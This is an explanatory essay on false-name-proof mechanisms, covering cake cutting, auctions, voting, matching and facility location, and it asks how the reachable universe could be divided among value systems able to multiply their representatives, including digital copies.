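# False-name-proof division when value systems can multiply their representatives

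## What is being divided, and why would extra representatives win a larger share?

False-name-proof division is the study of rules for dividing a resource so that no party gains by using more than one identity or by misreporting what the resource is worth to it. Such rules are needed because many division rules give a share to each claimant, meaning whatever unit the rule counts, such as a person, household or account. A party that can appear as several claimants therefore collects several shares. Its extra identities are called false names, or Sybils in computer science.

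The largest resource anyone has proposed dividing is the reachable universe, and the parties to that division are value systems. A value system is a set of aims for how resources should be used, which many separate agents may share, as utilitarians or the followers of a religion do. Its representatives are the people, copies, delegates or accounts that claim a share on its behalf. If some representatives are software, a value system can add more about as easily as one copies a file, so a rule that looks fair among a fixed set of people may reward whichever value system copies fastest.

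### Cutting a cake

Economists and mathematicians model division as cutting a cake, a metaphor that goes back to Hugo Steinhaus's work in the 1940s. Division is difficult when people want different parts of the cake, such as the strawberries or the cookies, and the same problem arises with shared computer time or energy. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) represents the cake as the line from 0 to 1. Each claimant has a valuation, which assigns a number to every piece. The whole cake is worth 1 to each claimant, and the value of two pieces that do not overlap is the sum of their separate values. A division rule takes the valuations that claimants report and gives each claimant a piece, and it may throw some cake away.

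Suppose a cherry covers the first tenth of the cake. Ben wants the cherry and nothing else. Ada likes every part equally, so she values a piece by its length. They use cut-and-choose, in which Ada cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally and Ben takes the one he prefers. Ada cuts in the middle, Ben takes the half with the cherry, and Ada gets the other half.

This division is proportional, which means that each of n claimants gets at least 1/n of the whole by its own valuation. Ada has exactly 1/2 and Ben, with the entire cherry, has 1. It is also envy-free, meaning that neither would rather have the other's piece. But it is not Pareto efficient, which would require that no other division make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Ben's piece includes a part, four tenths of the cake, that he has no use for. If Ada got that part too, she would have 0.9 and Ben would still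 have 1.

Ada can also win a larger share by lying. She cuts just after the cherry, as if it were worth as much to her as the rest of the cake, and Ben takes the cherry and leaves her nine tenths. Cut-and-choose is therefore not strategyproof, since under a strategyproof rule a party with a single identity never gains by misreporting its valuation. The lie is risky if Ada doesn't know Ben's tastes, because he would take the big piece if he liked the whole cake. For that reason, Steven Brams and his co-authors had earlier counted the procedure as strategyproof in a weaker sense. Chen and colleagues require the stricter sense, which matters for parties clever enough to multiply themselves because it rules out gains from lying even when a claimant knows everyone else's valuation.

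A rule that throws the whole cake away is envy-free, because nobody has anything to envy. If the rule must hand out everything, an envy-free division is always proportional, but a proportional division among three or more claimants can still leave envy. Envy-free divisions are hard to find. According to *Truth, Justice, and Secrecy* (2025), the problem for more than three claimants stayed open until Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie solved it in 2016.

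### The universe as a cake

The reachable universe fits this model fairly well, because the supply is finite and the parts differ. The expansion of space carries galaxies away from us, and the more distant ones recede faster. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) explains that only galaxies within a few billion light-years are potentially reachable, and *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts their number at about 4 billion.

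Almost nobody owns any of this yet. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that most future resources lie in outer space, even counting only the solar system, so today's borders and property titles offer no stable framework for them. They also expect a society with access to space to outgrow one without it until the second is helpless in a conflict. Some proposals for settling ownership in advance are already quite specific. In the epilogue of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario offered as a recommendation for how governments should handle advanced AI, people hold claims on galaxies and can sell them. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) suggests that every colonising probe carry an AI system that enforces property rights on arrival.

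*On Owning Galaxies* argues that advanced AI systems might respect one another's property but have no interest in respecting ours. If so, the choice of division rule would hardly matter, because any such rule needs someone able and willing to enforce it. The theory of false names assumes such an enforcer exists.

Bostrom, a philosopher, and Shulman, a researcher who has often written with him, suggest three levels for a fair minimum, and think the case for each is plausible but weaker than the case for the one before. First, everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. Second, everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, provided no extraterrestrials have a claim. Third, humanity as it now exists should hold a large slice, perhaps 10 percent, spread widely among its members. They offer these suggestions very tentatively, and *Comment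 on Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, evidently by one of the two, describes their document as what remains of an abandoned book.

If each of the 4 billion galaxies had as many stars as the Milky Way, about 400 billion, a quadrillionth share would give each person 1.6 million stars. Most galaxies are smaller, so the true figure is lower. Giving eight billion people a quadrillionth each would use 0.0008 percent of the total. The third level splits 10 percent evenly among the same eight billion people, which gives each of them 12,500 quadrillionths.

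Population growth also affects these two minimums differently. The 10 percent goes to a group whose membership is already settled, so it stays fixed. The quadrillionth goes to each person, so the total rises with the number of people. If humanity came to include copies of human minds, a population of eight billion would need only seventeen doublings to pass a quadrillion, at which point the guaranteed shares would use up the whole universe.

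### Counting heads

The simplest rule gives every representative an equal share, so a value system with *a* representatives gets *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the whole when its rivals have *b*. If two value systems have ten representatives each, they split the whole equally. If one then grows to ninety while the other stays at ten, it gets 90 percent, even though nobody has changed their mind. The representatives' shares are still equal, but each has dropped from a twentieth of the whole to a hundredth.

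The first extra representatives raise a value system's share the most. Against ten rival representatives, adding an eleventh raises the share from 50 to 52.4 percent, while adding a ninetieth raises it by only about a tenth of a percentage point. The gain never reaches zero, so when representatives take almost no resources to create, each side always has a reason to add another. If both sides reach ninety, each is back to half, and they have used resources to create 160 extra representatives.

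Extra names also win a larger share under more refined rules. Under any proportional rule, each of n claimants gets at least 1/n of the total by its own valuation. A party that enters under k of the n names, all reporting its true valuation, gets at least k/n, because the values of its portions add up. With 90 of 100 names, it is guaranteed at least 90 percent. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) makes the same point about cake-cutting, where a proportional rule gives a larger portion to a player who submits several identities. The guarantee that protects a small claimant from large ones applies to each name separately, and the impossibility results for cake-cutting limit how far any fair rule can avoid that.

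Extra names help only with parts of the resource that more than one party wants, at least under a Pareto-efficient rule. If only one party wants a stretch of cake, efficiency requires the rule to give it that stretch, however many representatives the others have. For example, Chen and colleagues have a rule for claimants who each want certain stretches of the cake, value those stretches purely by length, and have no use for the rest. With two claimants, the rule gives each the stretches that it alone wants, then divides the stretches that both want so that the two totals are as equal as possible.

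Suppose one value system wants the left six tenths of a cake and another wants the right six tenths, so both want the middle two tenths. If each sends one representative, they split the middle and get half the cake each. If the right-hand system sends two, an equal three-way split would give it two thirds of the cake. That is more than the six tenths it wants, so it takes all six tenths, including the whole disputed middle, and the other system keeps four tenths. Sending more representatives would gain it nothing, because it already has everything it wants.

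Perhaps less of the universe is disputed in this way than one would fear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that some groups may want habitable planets, or care specially about our own solar system, while others are indifferent to location. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, wherever it occurs. If they took every reachable galaxy except the Milky Way, and people with common-sense values took the Milky Way, each side would get a future close to the best it could imagine. Bostrom and Shulman consider a similar split, with 0.01 percent of resources for humans and 99.99 percent for digital minds that turn resources into well-being very efficiently. They guess that by ordinary human values this would be over 90 percent as good as humans having everything.

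The hard cases are value systems for which twice the resources are always twice as good. For such a system, the ten-billionth star is worth as much as the first, so two of these systems with different plans for the stars compete over every one. Forethought expects little gain from trade between such systems, and expects them to become more common as people grow rich enough to satisfy their other wants. Because the whole cake is in dispute, the head-count arithmetic applies to all of it.

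### Three ways to multiply

A party can add representatives by inventing them, by recruiting them or by making them.

An invented identity has no separate agent behind it. For example, one person might open ninety accounts and collect whatever they receive. A recruited delegate is a separate agent who joins the division at someone else's request and hands over the proceeds, whether for pay, from loyalty or under a contract. A genuine copy is a new mind that has the original's aims and can hold its share and spend it as it likes.

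Checking that a distinct mind is behind every name would stop invented representatives. It would not stop delegates, who really are who they claim to be. It would confirm that a copy is a distinct mind, but would not settle whether the copy is morally owed a share of its own.

Copying makes this old problem look worse for digital minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that the population of software minds could grow as much in a fraction of one lifetime as the human population does in several centuries. An equal stipend for every mind would then fall below what a human needs to live. They compare this with a world in which people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, and they expect any such society would restrict reproduction. If people could duplicate themselves exactly, Shulman and Bostrom expect constitutional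 changes too, such as making a person and their copies share a single vote.

More ordinary proposals face the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* says that a basic income needs a limit on how many children one person may create at society's expense. A Foresight Institute summary of talks on property in space warns that a per-head dividend from space resources would need a head count taken at a single instant, or people would breed or migrate to exploit it. Handing out the universe in stages worsens the problem because it leaves time to multiply between rounds. When *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* proposed assigning nearby space now and each more distant shell later, a reader objected that people would clone themselves or raise offspring with their own aims, possibly in secret. The author conceded the danger and suggested counting all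 clones of an entity as one, which doesn't solve the problem of offspring.

All three differ from lying about one's valuation. Ada's lie about the cherry changed her reported tastes but left the number of claimants at two, whereas a party with ninety names can report its tastes truthfully under each one. A rule can prevent claimants from gaining by lying and still let them gain by adding names, as another rule from Chen and colleagues shows. It cuts the cake into n pieces, each worth exactly 1/n to every claimant, and gives each claimant one piece at random. Such a cut always exists, though nobody has a general method for finding it. No claimant can raise its expected value by lying, because a random piece from any cut into n is worth 1/n on average. Yet a party with ninety of a hundred names receives ninety pieces, worth exactly 90 percent of the cake to it.

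### Whose gain is a copy's gain?

Whether a party wants to copy itself depends on what it values. A party with agent-neutral values cares about what happens to resources, not who holds them, so resources held by a copy are as good as its own. Someone who wants the galaxies filled with happy beings, or with temples to a particular god, has agent-neutral values. Agents with self-regarding values each want resources for themselves, so two with identical tastes are still rivals.

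Suppose twenty claimants each receive 5 percent of the whole, and one of them makes a copy that also receives an equal share. Each of the twenty-one shares is now about 4.8 percent. If the claimant's values are agent-neutral, the original and the copy together control 9.5 percent for the same purpose, nearly double what that purpose received before. If its values are self-regarding, the original's share has fallen from 5 percent to 4.8 and it has gained a competitor. A self-regarding claimant profits from invented accounts, and from delegates or copies that it can bind to hand over their shares, but it loses by making a copy that is free to keep its own share.

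Some selfish people, as well as generous ones, would benefit from resources that go to their copies. Forethought mentions people who might want ever more shrines to their own image, which a copy with the same face could build just as well. It also mentions people who would regard 2,000 blissful copies of themselves as twice as good as 1,000, and for them a copy's good fortune is partly their own. But a collector who wants to personally own galaxies gets nothing from a copy's collection.

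The agent-neutral case may be easy to arrange among digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman observe that AI systems with non-indexical goals, which make no reference to "me" or "mine", can be copied to produce a population of agents with identical motives. They conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, we must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

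## How do false names defeat auctions and votes?

The theory of false names began with internet auctions. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, researchers at the Japanese telephone company NTT, noticed that a bidder could open several email accounts and bid from each. After conference papers in 1999 and 2000, they set out the full theory in *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (2004). An auction is false-name-proof, by their definition, if bidding honestly under one name is best for each bidder whatever the others do. In their model, a bidder can use any number of names from a private stock but cannot pose as another real bidder. The auctioneer sees only the names and cannot tell which belong to the same bidder.

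This definition of false-name-proofness also counts not bidding as an option. Someone who doesn't bid wins nothing and pays nothing, so honest bidding under a false-name-proof rule must never result in a loss. Economists call this a participation constraint, and the main impossibility result depends on it.

### An auction that charges for harm

A combinatorial auction sells several goods at once and lets people bid on any bundle of them. The standard design is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total value according to the bids. Each winner then pays for the loss it causes the other bidders, which is the highest total value they could have had without it minus the value they get with it. With a single good, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

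A bidder with one name has no reason to lie. Its net gain is its own value for what it wins, plus the value the others get, minus the value the others would have had without it. The bidder's report can't change the last amount, so the bidder gains most when the sum of the first two is as large as possible. The auctioneer maximizes that sum when the bidder reports its true values.

Suppose two goods, A and B, are for sale. Carla offers 10 for the pair and nothing for either good alone. Dan values each good at 4 and the pair at 8. If Dan bids honestly, Carla wins both goods and pays 8, the value Dan would have gotten if she hadn't bid. If Dan exaggerates under his own name and bids 18 for the pair, he wins but pays 10, a loss of 2.

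Instead he enters as two bidders, one offering 9 for A and the other 9 for B. These bids total 18, which beats Carla's 10, so Dan's names win both goods. The auctioneer sets the price of A at the value the other bidders lose because of the name that won it. Without that name, Carla would get both goods, for a value of 10. With it, the other bidders get a value of 9, all of which goes to Dan's second name. The price of A is therefore 1, and by the same reasoning so is the price of B. Dan pays 2 for goods he values at 8. The seller's revenue drops from 8 to 2, and the goods go to the person who values them less.

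The trick works because each name pays only for the harm it adds to what the other has already caused. Dan's two names together deprive Carla of goods worth 10 to her, but once one name has bid 9, the other appears to add almost no harm.

A bidder can gain by splitting into several names even without exaggerating any values. In an example from Yokoo and colleagues, a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and faces a rival who offers 12 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder wins both and pays 12. Under two names, each bidding 7 for one good, the bidder wins both and pays 5 for each. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, describe how a bidder can also gain by abandoning a name. One rival bids 100 for A and B together, another bids 40 for A, and the manipulator wants only B, which is worth 20 to her. If she bids honestly, she wins nothing.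 But if one of her names bids 100 for A and another bids 60 for B, both win, and the price of B is zero. She takes B and abandons the first name without paying the 40 it owes for A. The usual definition of false-name-proofness does not cover this trick, though most of the known false-name-proof auctions withstand it.

### Why no efficient auction is safe

Changing the VCG auction's prices cannot fix it, because Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is also Pareto efficient. In a setting with payments, Pareto efficiency means that the goods always go where their total value is highest. Two goods are enough for the proof, and it works with Carla and Dan's numbers.

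Suppose first that Carla faces two separate people. Eve values A at 9 and has no use for B, and Finn values B at 9 and has no use for A. The efficient outcome gives A to Eve and B to Finn. It would still do so if Eve valued A at only 1.01, since 1.01 plus Finn's 9 is more than 10. In that case the rule could not charge Eve more than 1.01, or she would do better not to take part. An Eve who values A at 9 can always claim to value it at 1.01, so the rule cannot charge her more than 1.01 either. The same limit applies to Finn.

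Suppose one person, Gwen, replaces Eve and Finn, and she values each good at 9 and the pair at 18. An efficient rule gives her both goods. She could enter under two names, bid as Eve and Finn did, and pay at most 2.02 in total. To remove any incentive to do this, the rule must charge her no more than 2.02 when she bids under one name.

In the last case, Dan takes Gwen's place again. An efficient rule must now give Carla the pair, because 10 is more than 8. But Dan can claim Gwen's values under a single name and take both goods for at most 2.02. The low price that stops Gwen from splitting her bid gives Dan a reason to lie, so any efficient rule fails against one kind of cheating or the other.

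The theorem assumes that bidders care only about the goods they get and the money they pay, that each knows its own values, that honesty is each bidder's best strategy whatever the others do, and that the participation constraint holds. It does not assume that unwanted goods can be thrown away freely or that the rule treats all names alike.

Some of these conditions can be relaxed. Lesca, Todo and Yokoo (2014), in *Coexistence of Utilitarian Efficiency and False-name-proofness in Social Choice*, study groups that choose one outcome for everybody and can charge or pay their members. They find the same impossibility for almost any range of preferences under the participation constraint, but when they drop it, they construct two rules that are both efficient and false-name-proof. Such rules suit a group whose members cannot refuse to take part, even when taking part leaves them worse off.

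The other way to deal with false names is to give up efficiency. The simplest false-name-proof auction sells all the goods as a single lot to the highest bidder, at the second-highest bid. Dan gains nothing from extra names there, because a losing name can only raise the price. But if Carla faces Eve and Finn, the lot goes to Carla, who values it at 10, when selling the goods separately would have produced a total value of 18. More refined rules sell smaller bundles and price each one at the highest rival bid that overlaps with it. Someone who buys a bundle in two parts then pays two such prices instead of one. In the worst case, these rules do little better than the single lot. Lesca and colleagues cite a result that a false-name-proof auction of m goods can guarantee no more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible value, which is a fifth for nine goods.

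The VCG auction is safe from false names when the goods are not complements. It was vulnerable in Carla's case because A was worthless to her without B. Yokoo and colleagues show that extra names never help if the units are identical and each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. Value systems for which twice the resources are always twice as good meet this condition, provided the stars are much alike. An auction among them would resist false names, but the system with the highest bid per star would get every star. The others could get only a share of the proceeds, and if the auctioneer divided the proceeds equally among the names, a system could again gain by adding names.

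### Votes that cannot count

Elections have no prices to discourage extra names. With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, since nobody gains by voting for the option they like less. But one supporter of A who faces two supporters of B can win by voting under three names. Conitzer and Yokoo cite the worldwide poll that chose the "New Seven Wonders of the World", where people needed only an email address to vote online and could also buy additional votes.

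*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) identifies the anonymity-proof rules that treat all options alike. A rule is anonymity-proof if no voter ever gains by abstaining or by casting extra votes, which may differ from one another. With two options, the most responsive such rule follows a unanimous vote and otherwise tosses a fair coin. With more options, it draws two at random and applies the same procedure to that pair. The only other rules in the class sometimes ignore the votes and pick an option at random.

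A supporter of A cannot cheat this rule. If everyone else votes for A, A wins anyway. If the others are divided, a coin toss decides whatever the supporter does. If everyone else votes for B, one vote for A forces a coin toss, and a second vote for A adds nothing.

A short argument in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) explains why no rule can do better. If a voter's ballot is cast again under a new name, the copy cannot improve the result for that voter, or people would cast copies. It cannot make the result worse either, or an honest voter with the same opinion would abstain. So the copy changes nothing, and the result can depend only on which opinions are present, not on how many people hold them. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove this for rules that do not use chance, but with two options the same argument applies to each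 option's probability of winning. Once each option has at least one vote, a rule that treats the options alike must give each a probability of one half, even if the vote is a hundred to one.

Voters who are choosing a set of items can avoid the coin toss if they judge each item separately, so that adding it to the set is either always an improvement or never one. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that the false-name-proof and strategyproof rules that leave every set possible then include each item either if at least one person votes for it or only if everybody does. If the voters were deciding which galaxies to leave untouched, a single voter could protect a galaxy under the first version or open it to use under the second. The number of voters on each side again doesn't matter, and when they disagree, a default decides instead of a coin toss.

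### Making extra votes cost something

These results assume that additional names are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that a voter's first vote costs nothing, each further vote costs c, and winning is worth 1. Their rule still follows a unanimous vote. When both options have votes, the leader wins with probability 1/2 plus c times its lead, capped at 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of one vote gives a 65 percent chance of winning, a lead of two gives 80 percent, and a lead of four guarantees a win. An extra vote never raises the chance by more than 0.15, so it is never worth more than it costs.

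Chance affects the outcome only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c), where c is the cost of a vote divided by the value of victory. If voters' opinions are independent, a lead that small becomes rarer as the electorate grows, and the probability that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1. That is far better than the coin toss, but the lead needed for certain victory grows as c falls. If a representative costs a billionth of what its side stands to win, the majority needs a lead of 500 million.

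A value system has a further advantage over a lone cheat because its supporters can split the cost of extra votes. In a two-against-two tie with c at 0.15, the two supporters of A can agree to cast one more vote each. Their chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, so each gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. To prevent this, Wagman and Conitzer have to make each additional vote count for less as the number of supporters grows. The resulting rule barely responds to voters' preferences. If c is 0.1, a two-to-one majority in a very large electorate wins only about 57 percent of the time.

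An alternative is to check the identities of some voters. Conitzer and Yokoo describe an election in which the organisers ask for identification only from the leading side, and only from one more voter than the other side has in total. Nobody can respond under two names, so the organisers remove any name that doesn't respond and count again. This protects majority rule from invented voters, but not from recruited delegates.

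### Three seats for the Soviet Union

In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained two extra votes through delegates of this sort. The Allies were planning the United Nations, whose General Assembly would give each member one vote. At the Yalta conference in February, Stalin's government asked for separate membership for two Soviet republics, Ukraine and White Russia (now Belarus). Britain and the United States promised in the protocol, reproduced in The National Archives' *Yalta Conference*, to support admitting both as original members.

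The three leaders kept the bargain secret until the *New York Herald Tribune* discovered part of it six weeks later. According to Time's *The Tangled Web*, the White House then explained that if the Soviet Union got three votes, the United States would ask for three as well. Harry Hopkins, an adviser to President Roosevelt, had already raised the question of extra American votes for the sake of parity in a message of 13 February, listed in the Office of the Historian's *List of papers*. After protests against the additional votes and the secrecy, the United States dropped its claim. The Soviet Union kept its three seats among the 51 founding members, which gave it about 6 percent of the votes instead of 2.

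An identity check would not have exposed the two republics, because they were real places with millions of inhabitants. They were useful to Moscow because it controlled how they voted. The American response also follows the pattern of the head-count contest. Permanent members had less to gain from multiplying their representatives in the Security Council, because the same protocol already let each of them block a decision on substance, and a second veto would have added nothing.

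### Where extra names do no good

The findings are better for matching, where a rule assigns objects such as school places without payments and each agent can use only one. Schools rank applicants by characteristics such as test scores. *False-name-proof Matching* (Todo and Conitzer, 2013) assumes that applicants can understate their scores but not inflate them, and that every school prefers stronger applicants.

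In a well-known procedure called deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This continues until there are no new rejections. A newcomer can never improve the result for any applicant already present, so false applicants only give their creator more competition.

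Deferred acceptance is false-name-proof in two senses. An applicant gains nothing from false accounts whose scores are no better than its own, even if it can take a place offered to any of them. It also gains nothing from false accounts with any invented scores, as long as it can take only the place offered to its real account.

Top trading cycles, an alternative procedure in which applicants trade their priorities at different schools, passes the first test but can fail the second. Suppose you have top priority at one school but prefer another. You could create a false applicant who has top priority at your preferred school, trade priorities with it, and enrol there under your real name. Todo and Conitzer show that the problem disappears only if the schools' rankings of applicants are similar enough to rule out such trades.

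All of this depends on each agent having a use for only one object. A value system content with one particular galaxy might fit the model, but one that wants as many galaxies as possible does not.

Facility location concerns a shared outcome. Suppose a town must build one library along a road, and every resident wants it close to home. Choosing the median address is strategyproof, but a resident can still gain by adding false names. If three people live at points 1, 2 and 3, the library goes to 2. The person at 1 can move it to 1 by adding two false residents at that address.

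*False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) identifies every false-name-proof rule for placing the library that does not use chance, treats all names alike and is Pareto efficient. Each rule has a fixed point α, chosen before anybody reports an address. If there are reported addresses on both sides of α, the library goes to α. If all the addresses lie on one side, it goes to the one nearest α. Extra reports can move the library towards α but never away from it. Nobody gains from such a move, because the resident nearest α already has the library at their address and the others on that side want it farther from α.

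The longest distance anyone has to travel is at most twice the smallest achievable, and no strategyproof rule without chance can guarantee better. The total distance, however, can be many times its minimum. If α lies at the left end of the road, with one resident at 0 and ninety-nine at 1, the library goes to 0 and the residents' distances add up to 99. Placing it at 1 would have reduced the total to 1. Todo and colleagues prove that for every false-name-proof rule, even one that uses chance, the worst-case ratio of total distance to its minimum grows in proportion to the number of residents.

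The same rule could divide a resource between two value systems if each point on the road stands for the percentage that one of them receives. Suppose α is 50. Representatives of one system report 100 and those of the other report 0, so the outcome is an equal split, whether each system has ten representatives or one has ninety and the other ten. The split would move only if everybody wanted it on the same side of 50. But the equal shares result entirely from choosing α = 50, and somebody has to make that choice without counting representatives. With three or more value systems, the possible divisions no longer lie along a line, and the theorem does not apply.

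## Can a division treat every name fairly and still make extra names worthless?

Choosing α in advance settles a division between two value systems, but a rule for any number of claimants must calculate the shares from their reports. Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, showed that such a rule can be both envy-free and false-name-proof only if it discards some of the cake. If every claimant wants the whole cake, the rule wastes at least a quarter of it with three claimants and nearly all of it with many.

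The paper's opening example is a research institute whose groups divide time on one shared computer into slots between nine and five. A group with a deadline wants more than its fair share, so it asks colleagues in groups without a deadline to apply for slots and hand them over.

Tsuruta and colleagues use the same piecewise uniform valuations as Chen and colleagues, under which each claimant values the stretches it wants purely by length. If those stretches have a total length of L, a piece that contains a length x of them is worth x/L. This restriction makes the impossibility results stronger, because a rule that fails on these valuations also fails on any wider class that includes them.

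The rule may use chance, in which case claimants care about the average value of what they receive. Suppose a claimant's real name is i, its true valuation is v and the other claimants report w. The rule is false-name-proof if, whatever v and w are,

v(fᵢ(v, w)) ≥ v(fᵢ(v′, w, s)) + Σⱼ v(fⱼ(v′, w, s)).

Here f is the piece that the rule gives to each name, v′ is any report under the real name, and s is any set of reports under any number of false names. The sum runs over those false names. The left side is what the claimant gets from one honest report, and the right side is what all its names receive together, judged by its true valuation. With no false names, the condition is strategyproofness.

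### Two impossibility proofs

Suppose Hana and Ivo both like every part of the cake equally. A proportional rule must give each at least half, so each gets exactly half. If a third person with the same tastes joins them, each gets a third. Now suppose the third person is a false name of Hana's. The rule receives the same three reports and hands out the same three pieces, so Hana collects two thirds instead of half. Therefore, no proportional rule can be false-name-proof.

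Using a lottery does not make extra names worthless. If the rule gave the whole cake to a name drawn at random, Hana could still raise her average share from a half to two thirds by adding a second name.

Tsuruta and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof rule is both envy-free and Pareto efficient, so replacing proportionality with envy-freeness doesn't help if the rule must also be efficient. If Hana and Ivo both want the whole cake, envy-freeness requires pieces of equal length, and efficiency requires the rule to hand out all of it. Each again gets half, three names get a third each, and the rest of the proof is the same.

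Any two of the three properties can hold together. Handing out nothing is false-name-proof and envy-free. Letting claimants take whatever they want of the remaining cake, in the order they logged in, is efficient. It is also false-name-proof, because a later name gets only what the earlier ones have left, so Hana gains nothing by adding one. Splitting each stretch equally among the names that want it is envy-free and efficient, but Hana can exploit it by adding names, as before.

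### A rule that halves the shares

Tsuruta and colleagues propose a rule that is envy-free but not efficient. It first cuts the cake wherever a stretch that some claimant wants begins or ends, so that everyone who wants part of a segment wants all of it. If n claimants want a segment, the rule cuts it into 2^(n−1) equal parts, gives each of them one part at random and throws away the rest. A sole claimant therefore gets the whole segment, two get half each, three get a quarter each and four get an eighth each.

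In the paper's worked example, Hana wants the whole cake, Ivo wants the stretches from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 1, and Jun wants everything from 0.2 onwards.

| Segment | Who wants it | Length each receives | Length thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Hana | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | Hana, Jun | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | Hana, Ivo, Jun | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | Hana, Jun | 0.05 | 0 |
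| 0.7 to 1 | Hana, Ivo, Jun | 0.075 | 0.075 |

Hana receives 0.45 of the cake, Jun 0.25 and Ivo 0.15, and the rule throws away the last 0.15. By their own valuations, Hana gets 45 percent of what she wants, Jun 31 percent and Ivo 25 percent. Jun and Ivo both get less than the third a proportional rule would guarantee them.

If Ivo adds a false name that wants the same two stretches, four names want each stretch and each name gets an eighth of it. Ivo's two names together collect 0.15, the same as he had before. If he adds a second false name, his total falls to about 0.11.

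The first false name gains Ivo nothing, but it halves what Hana and Jun get from the disputed stretches and doubles the amount discarded there. The definition of false-name-proofness doesn't account for this harm because it assumes that claimants care only about their own pieces. A value system that wanted galaxies left untouched would welcome the waste and could increase it by entering under a second name. Somebody would also have to keep everyone away from the discarded part permanently, because claimants who expected it to be divided later by head count would have a reason to add names.

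Lying about one's tastes brings no gain on average under this rule, but it can make the outcome riskier. Suppose Ivo wants only the left half of a cake and Hana wants all of it. If Ivo is honest, he is certain to get half of what he wants. If he claims to want the whole cake, the rule may cut it down the middle and give each of them one side at random, so he gets either everything he wants or nothing. A claimant who enjoys risk might prefer to lie. Value systems for which twice the resources are always twice as good would be indifferent, since only the average matters to them.

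### How much must go to waste

No other rule of this kind can do better in the worst case, which is when everybody wants everything. Suppose n names all want the whole cake. Envy-freeness requires the rule to give them equal shares, which we can call s(n). Any party with one name could add another and collect two shares of s(n + 1). To make that unprofitable, the rule must ensure that

2 × s(n + 1) ≤ s(n).

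Each added name must therefore at least halve every name's share. A single name can get no more than the whole cake, so two can get at most a half each, three a quarter each, and n at most 1/2^(n−1) each. Together they get at most n/2^(n−1) of the cake, which is exactly the total they get under the halving rule.

| Names that all want everything | Largest possible share for each | Total handed out |
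|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 percent | 100 percent |
| 3 | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| 10 | about 0.2 percent | about 2 percent |
| 20 | about 0.0002 percent | about 0.004 percent |

If 33 names competed for 4 billion galaxies, each would get less than one galaxy. If each galaxy had as many stars as the Milky Way, 72 names would get less than one star each.

These losses occur even if nobody cheats, because the rule must treat honest claimants as though some might be false. They also give supporters of the same cause a reason to withdraw. Suppose ten people with the same agent-neutral values face one rival. With eleven names, each gets 1/1,024 of the cake, so the ten together get about 1 percent. If nine of them stay away, the cause gets half. Supporters who can coordinate do best to send one representative, while those who fail to coordinate leave little for their own cause or any other.

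Mazorra Roig (2023), in *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms*, proves a related result about dividing jointly produced value. Apart from trivial cases, no rule that treats names alike can stop one party from gaining by posing as several and also stop several parties from gaining by posing as one.

Tsuruta and colleagues used envy-freeness to prove the limit, and they asked whether some false-name-proof rule without it would waste less. Their own first-come rule wastes nothing that anybody wants, but it needs an unforgeable record of arrival times. Without such outside information, dropping envy-freeness is not enough to avoid the limit. In *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, Mazorra and Della Penna prove the same limit on average payouts for every truthful rule that treats names alike, meaning that if two names swapped reports,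 they would also swap pieces. Under such a rule, names that make identical reports get equal value on average, so the halving argument still works.

Mazorra and Della Penna also allow any valuations, not only piecewise uniform ones, and describe a rule that reaches the limit. It adapts a rule by Elchanan Mossel and Omer Tamuz, and starts with a cut into n pieces that are each worth exactly 1/n to every claimant. With probability n/2^(n−1), the rule hands out these pieces at random. Otherwise it throws the entire cake away, so ten claimants would have about a 2 percent chance of getting anything. Nobody has a general method for finding the equal cut that the rule requires.

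Mazorra Roig finds the same limit when people share a sum that exists only if all of them contribute. So later work has extended the limit to other problems but has not improved on it. Tsuruta and colleagues point out that their proof that the halving rule is optimal covers only the worst case. They left open whether another rule could match it there, never do worse in other cases, and sometimes do better.

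### Letting each party collect only once

The waste disappears if each party can collect through only one of its names. Tsuruta and colleagues call a rule weakly false-name-proof if a party can never make any one of its names better off than its real name would be if it reported honestly under that name alone. In the earlier condition, the largest term on the right side replaces the sum. Todo and Conitzer used the same idea for school places. Assuming that each party collects through one name is realistic where people have to collect their share in person.

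In this case, the rule can divide each segment equally among the names that want it. In the three-claimant example, Hana, Ivo and Jun would each get a third of the two stretches they all want. Ivo's total would rise from 0.15 to 0.2, Jun's from 0.25 to 0.3 and Hana's from 0.45 to 0.5, with nothing thrown away. Tsuruta and colleagues prove that this rule is proportional, envy-free, Pareto efficient and weakly false-name-proof. Adding a false name doesn't help its owner, because it only makes the pieces smaller and the owner can collect just one of them.

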